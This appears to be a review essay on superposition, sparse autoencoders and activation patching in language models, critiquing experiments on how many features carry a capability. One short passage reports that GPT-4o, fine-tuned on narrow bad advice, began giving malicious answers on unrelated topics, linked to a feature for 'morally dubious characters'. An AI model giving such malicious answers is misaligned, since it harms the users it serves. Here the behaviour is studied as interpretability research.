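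The entries of a good dictionary match the model's own features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives conditions under which this should happen. It assumes that each activation is an exact sum of at most K features from a fixed set, and that the data contain a sufficiently rich range of combinations. Under these assumptions, any dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly and efficiently trades off its size against the number of entries it uses must either be the true one or need at least twice as many active entries on some inputs. This result is a good argument for looking for sparse dictionaries, but it does not directly apply to real SAEs because they leave a reconstruction error.

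Because of interference, patching one feature should also slightly change the readouts of others. In the pentagon, raising feature 1 from 0 to 1 adds 0.31 to the readouts of features 2 and 5. Among the 16,384 directions in Gemma-2-2B's stream, the change in any one other readout could be around 0.02. The patched feature's own readout is also slightly off, because its activation is clean but the features interfering with it still have their corrupted values. A full-residual patch avoids this mismatch by copying all the features at once. Interference could explain a small gap between the two patches, but hardly one of 60 percentage points on a task that really depends on three features.

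Elhage and colleagues found another reason to expect little interference on narrow tasks. The toy networks used nearly orthogonal directions for features that tended to occur together, and let these features overlap with ones that rarely accompanied them. If language models do the same, the features active on a set of similar prompts may be nearly orthogonal, even though the model as a whole has far more features than dimensions. Ordinary methods such as principal component analysis could then work well on such prompts but fail on broader text.

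### Composition and superposition

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, distinguishes composition from superposition, two strategies that are both called distributed representations. His examples, from Thorpe (1989), use neurons that are either on or off to represent coloured shapes. Four colours and four shapes make sixteen possible objects. A local code has one neuron for each object, so it needs sixteen. A compositional code has one neuron for each colour and each shape, so it needs eight, and it represents a green square by turning on the green neuron and the square neuron. A dense code gives each object an arbitrary binary number and needs only four neurons.

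The dense code has the most superposition, but a later neuron cannot pick out most colours or shapes from it with a linear function. In the compositional code, a later neuron can read any colour or shape directly, and the code also works for new combinations. Only the local code can represent any set of objects at once. If the compositional code represented a red circle and a blue square together, it would be unclear which colour belonged to which shape. The local code has no feature for red, but a linear function could still detect red by adding up the four neurons for red objects. Being able to read a variable off an activation therefore does not prove that the network represents it as a feature.

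Composition and superposition compete for the same space. With m on/off neurons there are 2^m patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2^n patterns, so at most m features fit. Objects that never occur together need only one pattern each, so up to 2^m of them fit, although reading them out requires a nonlinear function. Sparse features are an intermediate case because only a few are active at once. Most combinations never occur, so the network can use the spare patterns for more features. Thorpe also describes a mixed code of this kind, in which, for example, neurons A and B together mean green and D and E together mean square.

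For patching, composition matters more than superposition. Suppose the clean prompt is about a green square, the corrupted prompt is about a red circle, and the answer depends on both colour and shape. In a model with a compositional code, four features differ between the runs: green, square, red and circle. Copying the two colour features transfers the colour but leaves the shape wrong. A model with a separate feature for every object needs only two features copied, even if it stores all sixteen object features in superposition. Composition can therefore produce a gap between a small patch and the full-residual patch when k is smaller than the number of features the task combines.

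### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Researchers often cite polysemantic neurons as a sign of superposition, but they can also arise in other ways. A model may have no more features than dimensions and still rotate them away from the neuron axes, so that each neuron responds to several features. This is expected in the residual stream, where nothing favours the axes. It is more surprising in an MLP, but it can happen there too. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature. A neuron may also respond to several variables because the computation uses a mixture of them. For example, a network can multiply two unrelated variables, x and y, by computing (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, and its neurons then respond to their sum and difference.

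The features may also not be directions. A network might encode a variable nonlinearly, so that the meaning of a direction depends on the length of the activation vector or on what else is active. Finally, the code may have no meaningful features, as when a network memorises a list by giving each item an arbitrary binary number. Each neuron then responds to half the items, and those items have nothing in common.

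If the features are merely rotated, some set of at most m directions transfers the capability perfectly. If the code is nonlinear or arbitrary, even an excellent dictionary may have no small set of directions that transfers it. A large gap that persisted across good dictionaries would therefore fit such a code, or a capability that uses many features, better than superposition alone.

### Computing in superposition

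The toy model so far only stores features and reads them back. Elhage and colleagues also trained a network to compute the absolute value of each of its inputs. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), an exact solution needs two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features exactly. Given 100 sufficiently sparse features, the network computed approximate absolute values for more than 20 of them by using the same neurons for several features. In one learned arrangement, one neuron responded strongly to feature A and weakly to feature B, and a second neuron suppressed the false signal that A caused in B's output.

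Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, study a harder task. The input has m features, each on or off, with only a few on at once, and the network must compute the AND of every pair. The obvious design uses one neuron per pair, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 only if both inputs are 1. For a thousand features, this requires 499,500 neurons.

Their construction uses far fewer. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and becomes active if at least two of them are on. To check whether features 7 and 12 are both on, one averages all the neurons that receive both. If both are on, all of these neurons are active. If not, a few may still be active because of other features in their subsets, but this contributes little to the average. When the inputs are themselves in superposition, a single layer needs only on the order of √m neurons,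 ignoring logarithmic factors. Errors would accumulate across the layers of a deep network, so Hänni and colleagues add layers that clean up the interference, which raises the required width to about m^(2/3).

In such a network, many neurons compute each AND and each neuron helps compute many ANDs, so patching a single neuron would transfer little of any one result. But each result is one direction in the layer's output, so patching only that direction could transfer all of it. As in the storage case, the capability may depend on a single feature even though the computation is distributed over neurons.

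Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already lets a linear function read all the pairwise ANDs. A linear probe could therefore detect combinations that the network never learned to use, and some SAE features may do the same. Patching can help identify these unused combinations, because copying one that the later layers ignore leaves the output unchanged.

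The mathematics assumes that features are binary and sparse. Hänni and colleagues say it is an open question whether even a significant fraction of features in real networks are sparse, and they acknowledge that their whole view of neural computation could be "thoroughly confused".

### Evidence from real models

Superposition is easiest to demonstrate at the output of a language model. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens, each with its own output direction, so these directions must overlap. Stevinson and colleagues conclude from this, similar cases, and findings from intermediate layers that superposition is the norm in widely used architectures. But we can't infer from the overlap at the output how many variables the middle layers hold, and those are the layers where researchers usually apply SAEs.

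Liu and colleagues also work with the output directions. They first trained a toy model similar to the earlier one and controlled the amount of superposition by adjusting weight decay, which normally shrinks the weights during training. Under weak superposition, the network represented only the most frequent features, and its error came from the features it left out. Under strong superposition, it represented all the features, and its error came from their overlaps. The squared overlaps shrink in proportion to 1/m, and so did the error across a wide range of feature frequencies.

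They then examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap between output directions roughly followed 1/m. The size-dependent part of the models' loss fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted −1.

This is suggestive, but the first measurement is weaker evidence than it may appear because random directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. The loss exponent is more specific to the theory. However, Liu and colleagues treat each token as a feature and leave out the computations in the layers. They have to assume that the layers' contribution to the loss behaves similarly. Their results support superposition at the output but provide little evidence about more abstract features inside the model.

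Interference like that in the pentagon can also alter a network's decisions, at least in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks with too few dimensions for their classes and calculated which tiny change to an input should most easily cause a wrong answer. Changes found by a standard attack closely matched the prediction, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. Attacks on image transformers with an artificial bottleneck also had the predicted structure. In these experiments, however, the researchers had forced the features to overlap.

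The evidence about features inside language models comes mostly from studies of neurons and SAE dictionaries. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* concludes that early layers use superposition, representing individual features across several polysemantic neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and found many features that were interpretable and influenced the output. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million in use.

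Feature splitting can inflate that number, so it is not a count of the model's own features. Barez and colleagues add that dictionary learning can find interpretable features even without superposition, and Hänni and colleagues question how much evidence its success provides about the superposition hypothesis. The hypothesis is about whether a model uses more variables than it has dimensions, and there is still no independent way to count those variables in a language model.

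The theory has advanced faster than the evidence. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses the matrix F = WWᵀ to describe how all the features interact at once. Its example has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along a line at right angles to it. F stretches every vector in the plane by 3/2 and every vector along the line by 2. Each feature's share of a dimension is the reciprocal of its stretch, so rock, paper and scissors get 2/3 each, and heads and tails get 1/2 each. For the pentagon, F stretches everything by 5/2, so each feature's share is again 2/5. The paper proves that when the features in the toy model use all the available capacity, each one ends up in a single subspace where F stretches every vector equally, and interferes only with the other features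 there.

They also distinguish two reasons for overlap. Features that rarely occur together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, may share dimensions only to save space. Other features may share dimensions because they are related, like the days of the week, which can form a circle. In the game example, raising "rock" by 1 lowers the readouts of "paper" and "scissors" by 0.5 each. If the network uses this relationship, the side effect of a patch is part of the representation, and a better dictionary would not remove it.

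None of this establishes that large language models rely on superposition. Elhage and colleagues were very unsure which of their results would carry over to real networks, and were least confident about the geometric ones. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls superposition a useful working hypothesis that may yet be disproven, and compares it to the caloric theory of heat. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still described it as a hypothesis for these models, and Cammarata challenged it directly.

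## What the patching experiments measured

Capabilities look much more concentrated in some experiments with SAE features than in others. Removing a single feature can stop Gemma 3 from writing French, while Gemma-2-2B can still do most of a simple copying task with fifty removed. The experiments also differ in their interventions, dictionaries and controls, so differences between the capabilities themselves may explain only part of this contrast.

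### Chain-of-thought features in Pythia

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein tested whether a few SAE features can transfer the benefit of this prompting. They ran Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B on grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. They included three worked examples in the chain-of-thought prompt only.

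They recorded the residual stream at the last prompt token in layer 2. They ranked the SAE features by how much their activations differed between the chain-of-thought run and the plain run, then copied the top K from the chain-of-thought run into the plain one. K ranged from 2 to 128 in the preprint and from 1 to 256 in the published version. They measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer and, as a control, copied K random features instead.

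In Pythia-2.8B, copying two features raised the log-probability by more than 2.5 with a dictionary four times as wide as the residual stream, and by more than 3.2 with one eight times as wide. As the number of copied features (K) grew, these gains shrank to about 1.8 and 2.4. In Pythia-70M, copying features lowered the log-probability, eventually by about 8 with the smaller dictionary and 3 with the larger one. Random features often did better than the top-ranked ones in the larger model. Chen and colleagues concluded that many moderately active features share the useful information.

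The curve for the top-ranked features does not fit this conclusion well. If many features each carried part of the information, copying more of them should transfer more of it, but the gain was largest at two features and then declined. The case for a distributed representation therefore rests on the random control, which has several problems.

The most serious problem concerns the dictionaries. Chen and colleagues trained one SAE on chain-of-thought activations and another on plain ones, so entry 500 in one dictionary has no particular relation to entry 500 in the other. But the method subtracts the two lists of activations entry by entry and then combines them in one list before decoding, and the paper describes no step that matches the entries. If the experiment worked this way, the "top" features were not the ones that changed most, and the copied values ended up on unrelated directions.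 The top-ranked and random sets would both be arbitrary, so it would be unsurprising that the random ones did as well. They may have used a single dictionary for both runs, since the paper refers at one point to "the SAE encoder". The entries would then correspond, but the SAE would have to reconstruct activations from a type of prompt it had not seen in training.

The contents of the random sets are also unclear. The methods section describes drawing them from the full dictionary, but the results refer to features that chain-of-thought prompts had activated. If the sets came from the full dictionary, most of the small ones would have contained no feature that differed between the runs, and any gain from patching those would have to come from something other than a difference in the chosen features.

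The gains may include the effect of decoding alone. Chen and colleagues replaced the activation with the SAE's output and compared the resulting log-probability with the one before patching, which was probably measured without the SAE.

They report no full-residual patch either, so we can't express the gains as recovery. A rise of 3.2 in log-probability multiplies the probability by about 25, but that could be a rise from one in a million to 25 in a million. A full-residual patch would also have shown whether this site carries the benefit at all. At layer 2 of 32, before the model has written any steps, the last token may contain information about the kind of answer the prompt calls for, but probably not a solution to the problem.

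Finally, the features were barely interpretable. Chen and colleagues had a language model describe each feature and then predict its activations from the description. In Pythia-2.8B, the predictions' average correlation with the true activations was 0.056 for the chain-of-thought features and −0.013 for the plain ones. Overall, we can't tell from the experiment whether the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting depends on few features or many.

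### Removing induction features from Gemma-2-2B

Induction is the ability to continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains A followed by B and then A again, the model should predict B. A small experiment in 2026 measured how much of this ability Gemma-2-2B loses as more SAE features are removed from the residual stream at layer 12. It used 2,000 test sequences and a TopK SAE with 16,384 features, of which 100 are active at a time. The experiment ranked the features by comparing each one's average activation on these sequences with its average on matched controls. With the SAE's reconstruction in place, the model predicted B about 58 per cent of the time.

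| Top features removed | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Loss per additional feature |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 8.9 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 10.1 | 0.05 |

Removing 50 random features lowered accuracy by less than one point, so the selected features matter. But the model still answered about 48 per cent of questions correctly without them. Removing the last 25 selected features lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, so removing more features from the same list would probably not have eliminated the remaining accuracy quickly.

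The remaining ability could depend on features that the ranking missed. Later layers might also perform induction themselves, using token information that the other features still carry. Reconstruction error is an unlikely explanation because the baseline already excluded it.

Retraining the SAE with two other random seeds gave losses of 18.8 and 12.2 points for the top 50 features. The choice of dictionary can therefore make the same model look almost twice as dependent on 50 features for the same task. The individual features did not match between the dictionaries, although each dictionary's top five features included one that responded to the second occurrence of a recent token.

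The experiment also traced the top-ranked feature back to the attention heads of layer 12. Zero-ablating one head reduced the feature's activation by 57 per cent, which suggested a circuit of one head and one feature. However, mean-ablating the same head raised the activation by 7 per cent, and mean-ablating any single head changed it by no more than about 14 per cent. Zero-ablation, which put the model into an unusual state, made the mechanism look more concentrated than the gentler mean-ablation did. Noise had a similar effect in Zhang and Nanda's tests on factual recall.

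### Projecting a weight change onto SAE features

Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, report a much larger loss. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B-IT on 3,865 number theory problems and subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones to get a task vector. Adding this vector to the original model should transfer what the fine-tuned model learned. They picked the 14 of 34 layers in which some SAE feature was at least four times as active on number theory as on other kinds of maths. In these layers, they added either the whole task vector or only its projection onto the features specific to number theory.

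| Edit | Layers edited | Task vector kept | Number theory accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 29.6% |
| Projection onto SAE features | 14 | about 2.1% | 33.9% |
| Whole task vector | 14 | 100% | 39.4% |
| Whole task vector | 34 | 100% | 30.0% |

The projection discarded about 97 per cent of the task vector's length, which Lei and colleagues call its energy. Only the whole task vector in the 14 selected layers produced a statistically significant improvement in this table. A dictionary with 262,144 features instead of 16,384 kept about 3.5 per cent of the length and did no better.

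However, this experiment edited weights, not activations. A task vector describes how a computation changes, while SAE directions describe the states the computation produces. Lei and colleagues attribute the loss to this mismatch. The 97 per cent therefore does not measure how much of a capability lies outside a few features.

Even as a measure of the mismatch, the number is hard to interpret without a control that uses random directions. Lei and colleagues label these projections "rank-3". If that means three directions, projecting onto three random ones in a 2,560-dimensional stream would keep about √(3/2560), or 3.4 per cent, of the length, which is about as much as the SAE directions kept.

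The length kept also predicts the benefit poorly. Adding the whole task vector to all 34 layers kept its full length but gave lower accuracy than the projection. The difference between 33.9 and 39.4 per cent also falls just short of significance by the paper's own test (z is about 1.9, below the threshold of 1.96). The result is a reason for caution about filtering weight changes through an SAE, but it is weak evidence that mathematical skill needs many directions.

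### Verb agreement and choosing a name

Small sets of features have done much better on grammar. Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B make a verb agree with its subject. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" should continue with "does", not "do". They paired each prompt with a version whose subject was switched between singular and plural. For each SAE feature, they estimated how much the model's preference between the two verb forms would change if that feature took its value from the other prompt. They used gradients to make these estimates for all the features at once instead of patching each one separately.

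They then kept the features with the largest effects, set the others to their averages, and measured how much of the model's performance remained on new sentences. The score is 0 when everything is at its average and 1 for the intact model. The features came from SAEs on the residual stream, attention modules and MLPs, and each feature at each token position counted as one node. About 100 nodes preserved most of the performance in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did so in Gemma-2-2B. When they used neurons instead of features, preserving half the performance took around 1,500 nodes in Pythia-70M and around 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B.

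The comparison with neurons somewhat favours the features, because the circuits could include the SAEs' reconstruction errors as nodes, and each error node is an entire vector. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair, and the best achievable score was much lower without the residual-stream errors. They also left the first third of the circuit out of the test, because early features respond to specific words that the new sentences did not contain. When a relative clause separated the subject from the verb, 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B preserved only 21 per cent of the performance.

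Destroying the ability took far fewer features than preserving it. Removing only a few features eliminated the model's performance, whereas doing the same by removing neurons took hundreds in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B. Keeping and removing features give such different counts because the circuits work in several steps. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others help carry this information past the end of the clause, and others favour the matching verb form. The process needs all of these steps, so breaking one can be enough to stop it. A researcher could therefore call the same capability concentrated after an ablation and fairly distributed after a test of sufficiency.

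In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) made one of the most direct comparisons between a small edit and a full patch at the same site. They used indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and described each prompt by three attributes: the indirect object's name, the subject's name, and which came first. They intervened on groups of attention heads that earlier research had identified as stages of the circuit, not on the whole residual stream.

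To change an attribute, the researchers removed one SAE feature from the original activation and added one from the activation for the desired prompt, choosing the pair that brought the original activation closest to the desired one. Edit accuracy was the share of cases in which the model then predicted the same next token as it did with the entire desired activation patched in. For comparison, they built supervised features from the known attributes. For example, the feature for "Mary" as the indirect object was the average activation over prompts with that property minus the average over all prompts.

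The results depended strongly on the dictionary. TopK SAEs trained on prompts from this task came close to the supervised features, while standard SAEs trained on the same prompts did markedly worse. Changing more of the standard SAEs' features helped only slightly. Standard SAEs trained on general web text did worse still. As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained an SAE whose feature directions stayed at their random starting values, and it also performed much worse.

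The model, the task and the heads were the same throughout, so these differences are not evidence of where GPT-2 stores the names. A researcher with only the web-text SAEs would have found a large gap between the effects of the small edit and the full patch, and might have concluded that the information was distributed.

The good result may also be misleading, because the TopK SAEs had only three active features per activation, so replacing one changes a large part of the description. In an extreme case, a dictionary with around 100,000 entries could have a separate feature for every combination of the three attributes. Swapping one such feature would overwrite the entire activation, and the edit would look precise only because so few features were active. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the original activation each edit removed.

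### Single features that change behaviour

The French feature contrasts most sharply with the induction result. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that suppressing a single French-specific feature in Gemma 3 stopped the model from producing French. The model still understood French, and its general reasoning, as measured by the multiple-choice test MMLU, remained intact. The feature influences whether the model writes French, but the knowledge it needs to understand French must be elsewhere. Some of that knowledge may be in the reconstruction error, which feature edits cannot reach, as *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how models choose their output language, notes.

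*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) showed that changing individual features could stop a model from answering some biology questions correctly. Setting the features to zero was ineffective, so the researchers had to give them negative values, which these features never have in normal operation. This looks more like pushing the model away from an answer than deleting what it knows.

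In 2025, OpenAI researchers found a feature with much broader effects. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in narrow areas, it also gave malicious answers on unrelated topics. One SAE feature, associated with morally dubious characters, influenced this behaviour particularly strongly. Strengthening it in the original model produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. The feature probably changed the kind of character the model was imitating, while the rest of the network supplied the content, since one feature could hardly contain the details of all these answers.

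### Hesitation and accuracy in a reasoning model

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studied both a behaviour and a skill in the same model. It compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes long chains of reasoning before it answers. A transcoder is similar to an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation. The adapters predict only the difference between the two models' MLP outputs, using 8,192 features in each of 28 layers, or about 229,000 in total.

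The experiments started from a hybrid, the reasoning model with its original MLPs put back, which gave short answers and showed little sign of reasoning. Adding the complete adapter restored the long answers and typically recovered 50 to 90 per cent of the reasoning model's accuracy gain.

Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with words like "wait". Hu and colleagues identified 4,812 features that promote such words and 811 that respond to formatting tokens in the prompt. Together they make up about 2.4 per cent of the adapter. The table gives the number of times the model wrote "wait" per thousand tokens:

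| Features | Removed from the full adapter | Added to the hybrid alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | near 0 |
| Formatting features | – | 0.2 |
| Hesitation features | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 8.2 |

The two groups work together, because adding both had a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Removing or adding the 5,623 selected features had more effect than doing the same with as many as 50,000 random ones.

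Removing both groups more than halved the length of the answers but left accuracy unchanged on three of four benchmarks. On the fourth, a set of difficult competition problems, accuracy fell from 26 to 20 per cent. The hesitation features therefore control a noticeable part of how the model reasons, but they contribute little to most of its gain in accuracy.

Hu and colleagues also had a language model classify a sample of the adapter's features. About 48 per cent resembled ordinary language features, 37 per cent responded to technical content, and only 8.6 per cent seemed specific to reasoning. They infer that much of the improvement may come from better knowledge of the subject. This is plausible, but the number of features in a category does not measure how much those features contribute to accuracy.

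### One layer without a small set of features

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* reports 78 per cent recovery from patching a single residual-stream vector. Patches at layers 22 to 32 worked best, and patches at early layers had little effect. Because every patch copied the whole vector, recovery from a small number of sites does not show that a small number of features was responsible.

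The researchers also tested whether a single direction could influence the model's decision. They averaged the difference between the trained and original models' activations and added this average to the original model as one fixed vector. This shifted the model's preference between the right answer and the suggested wrong one, and cancelling the resulting change in the residual stream at a later layer removed almost the entire effect. This result can't be compared directly with the 78 per cent because they measured it as a change in preference.

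The training seems to have changed how the model responds to suggestions without adding knowledge. Before training, a suggestion made the model 52 percentage points more likely to choose the wrong answer on MMLU questions. After training, the increase was 0.1 points. Without suggestions, accuracy on the same kind of questions rose only from 58.4 to 58.5 per cent. The patch therefore probably helped the original model give answers it could often already work out.

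### Switching a behaviour or supplying a skill

These results suggest that a few features can switch on or off a behaviour the model is already capable of. Supplying a skill seems to take many features, because the intervention has to provide computations or intermediate results that the receiving model lacks.

The distinction explains why one feature can stop French production without affecting comprehension. It also explains why the hesitation features had so little effect on accuracy. But the numbers do not divide neatly:

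| Experiment | What the intervention had to provide or remove | Features involved |
|---|---|---|
| *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* | The tendency to write French | 1 |
| Makelov and colleagues | A different name or word order | 2, with the best SAEs |
| Marks and colleagues | The steps that make a verb agree with its subject | About 100 or 500 nodes for most of the effect |
| Hu and colleagues, hesitation | The tendency to write "wait" | 5,623 |
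| Hu and colleagues, accuracy | Changes to the MLPs in every layer | Up to about 229,000 for 50 to 90 per cent of the gain |

Patching two features was often enough to change the name, even though there are many possible names rather than just an on and an off state. This worked because the rest of the circuit was already in place and needed only one new piece of information. The number of separate pieces of information the receiving run lacks is therefore probably a better guide to whether a few features will be enough than whether the intervention is an on/off switch.

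Ordinary patching between two prompts rarely has to supply a whole skill. Both runs use the same weights, so the corrupted run already has the machinery to use the information or intermediate results it lacks. Experiments that transfer something between models with different weights better test whether a few features can supply a skill, although the receiving model may already have most of the skill.

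The hesitation result shows that switches can involve many features too. However, Hu and colleagues selected these features with fixed criteria and did not look for the smallest set that works, so a few hundred might have been enough. The induction experiment is a clearer counterexample to the idea that a few features can turn an ability off, since the model kept most of its accuracy without the top 50 features. But its later layers may have compensated, and ranking the features differently might have identified more important ones.

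There is less evidence that supplying a skill requires many features. The chain-of-thought experiment is too flawed to interpret, and the task-vector experiment changed weights. Hu and colleagues give the best support, but they measured the accuracy gain with the complete adapter and did not measure how it changed with smaller sets of features chosen for their effect on accuracy. The adapter they used for the hesitation tests had only about 1.4 active features per layer at each token, or roughly 40 across all layers. A skill could therefore need thousands of features over a whole benchmark but only a few dozen at any one token.

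Researchers could help separate the two kinds of transfer by copying features from a run on a different problem instead of the same one. If the benefit remained, the features would be acting as a general switch, and if it disappeared, they would have been carrying information about the particular problem. GSM8K would suit this test well because each problem needs its own calculation, while the chain-of-thought prompts all begin with the same three examples.

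## What the sparse autoencoder leaves out or splits apart

A gap between patching a few features and patching the whole residual stream can come from the SAE rather than the model. When Makelov and colleagues changed names in GPT-2 small, the same small edit worked well with one kind of SAE and badly with another. An SAE may leave information out of its features, so no selection of features can transfer it, or it may split one of the model's variables among several features, so a small selection transfers only part of it.

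### What the reconstruction error contains

Leaving the reconstruction error out of a patch could matter because the error is not just random noise. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark measured how well the error can be predicted from the original activation, using SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear function predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the error vector's variance, depending on the SAE, when tested on activations not used to fit it. The size of the error was easier to predict, at 70 to 95 per cent.

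A linear function can do this if, for example, the dictionary has no entries for three particular directions in the residual stream. The error then contains the activation's components along those directions, which a linear projection gives exactly. Engels and colleagues infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces. They also ruled out the possibility that the linear function was only correcting the length of the reconstructions, which in Gemma Scope are about 10 per cent shorter than the original activations. In that case the predicted error would have pointed along the activation, but the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

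The nonlinear error, the part that a linear function can't predict, is a bigger problem for patching. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, wider SAEs with the same number of active features had less linear error, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. Engels and colleagues suggest that the linear part contains features that a larger SAE would eventually learn, while the nonlinear part mostly does not. To test this, they trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, against 54 per cent for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. Both differences fit their suggestion, but they are small.

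Adding either part of the SAE's error back to the reconstruction improved next-token predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. If the nonlinear error stays constant as SAEs grow, then copying every feature of a much larger dictionary would still fall short of a full-residual patch. A larger SAE also may not help on a particular prompt, because large and small SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens badly.

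An experiment on Gemma-2-2B tested how the autoencoder's errors affect subject-verb agreement across a relative clause ("The girls that the assistants hate"). The researchers kept about 16,400 prompts on which the model clearly preferred the right verb form. They replaced the residual-stream errors at the last token with their averages in every layer except the last two. Performance fell to 0.13, on a scale where 1 is the intact model and 0 is the model with everything averaged. With the errors still averaged, restoring about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 to their normal values raised performance to between 0.75 and 0.85. Restoring features in layers 16 and 17 had little effect.

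So the errors contain information the task needs, and most of that information seems to pass through a small group of features a few layers later. A patch of 25 features might therefore recover little of the ability at layer 14 but most of it at layer 18. As with the neuron that completes "Nobel Peace", the restored values already include what earlier layers computed, so the result shows where the information passes through but doesn't locate the whole computation.

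It is unclear why the earlier SAEs missed this information. They may lack some features. Another possibility is that several layers build the later features piece by piece, and an SAE for a single layer would not learn the unfinished pieces. A third is that activations without their errors are so unusual that later layers malfunction. This last explanation can't fully explain the missing information, because patching the errors alone pushed the model towards the other verb form, so the errors must contain information about the particular prompt.

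### Information that is active almost everywhere

SAE training assumes that a few features from a long list can describe any activation. This works well for a variable like "Eiffel Tower", which is relevant to very few tokens, but much less well for position in a sentence, which the model may need at every token.

In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* (2026), Deng, Jin and colleagues added a small linear channel alongside the SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The channel can carry 24 directions of the activation straight to the reconstruction with no sparsity requirement, and the SAE describes the rest. They then removed different parts of the residual stream and measured the cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token, so lower values are better.

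| What they removed | Factor by which cross-entropy rose |
|---|---|
| The 24-dimensional component in the linear channel | 7.5 |
| The top 24 principal components | 2.8 |
| The 787 SAE features most closely aligned with the component | 2.9 |

Removing the component, which takes up about 1 per cent of the stream's dimensions, did far more damage than removing hundreds of aligned SAE features. The difference was even larger for topics. Removing the component lowered accuracy at classifying the subject of MMLU questions from 98.7 per cent to chance, while removing 2,048 topic-related features had almost no effect. A researcher who looked only at SAE features might conclude that the model spreads topic information over thousands of variables, when 24 directions may be enough.

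However, the factor of 7.5 is hard to interpret as an amount of information. Gemma-2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so uniform guessing would give a cross-entropy of about 12.5. If the intact model's cross-entropy was above 1.7, as is likely on ordinary text, removing the component made its predictions worse than uniform guessing. The model probably gave high probability to wrong tokens, which suggests that the removal disrupted its processing as well as withholding information. It is also odd that removing the top 24 principal components, which Deng and colleagues describe as geometrically almost identical to the component, did so much less damage.

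For patching, it also matters whether the component differs between the two runs. Part of it is the few coordinates with unusually large values (often called massive activations), which cancel if they are the same in both runs. Two prompts about landmarks also share a topic and a format. The component is more likely to contribute to a gap when the prompts differ in general character, such as when only one includes worked examples.

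Ordinary SAEs have no such channel, and they represent some of this information with dense features, which are active on a large share of tokens. Many researchers suspected that dense features were artifacts of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, using layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B and counting a feature as dense if it was active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense features from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, which produced far fewer dense features. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense features did not have this effect, so the dense features seem to reflect something in the residual stream itself.

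Not every dense feature corresponds to a variable the model uses. Gao and colleagues found that SAEs on GPT-2 small learned many dense features when 256 or more features could be active per token, especially at 512, and that these SAEs were noticeably less interpretable. With so many active features, an SAE can reconstruct activations well by learning something like principal components, regardless of which variables the model uses.

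Dense features cause two difficulties when patching only a few SAE features. The first is that they tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. SAE activations can't be negative, so the SAE needs two entries to represent a variable that can be positive or negative. Suppose the variable is −2 in the corrupted run and +3 in the clean run. Copying only the positive entry adds 3 but leaves the negative entry's −2 in place, so the variable ends up at +1. The patch makes only three fifths of the required change, even though the model uses a single direction for the variable.

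Some dense features also seem to change their meaning with the context. In one text, a pair at layer 12 separated facts about casinos from a passage about looking for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated health care from a press conference. Sun and colleagues strengthened such features as the model generated text and had a language model judge which of the two ideas the continuation resembled. For the pairs that worked best, the judge was undecided in 2 to 5 per cent of cases when it compared the continuation with examples from the same text, but in 53 to 80 per cent when the examples came from elsewhere. If this interpretation is right, copying a feature's value into a prompt about something else would not transfer the idea.

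### Feature splitting and feature absorption

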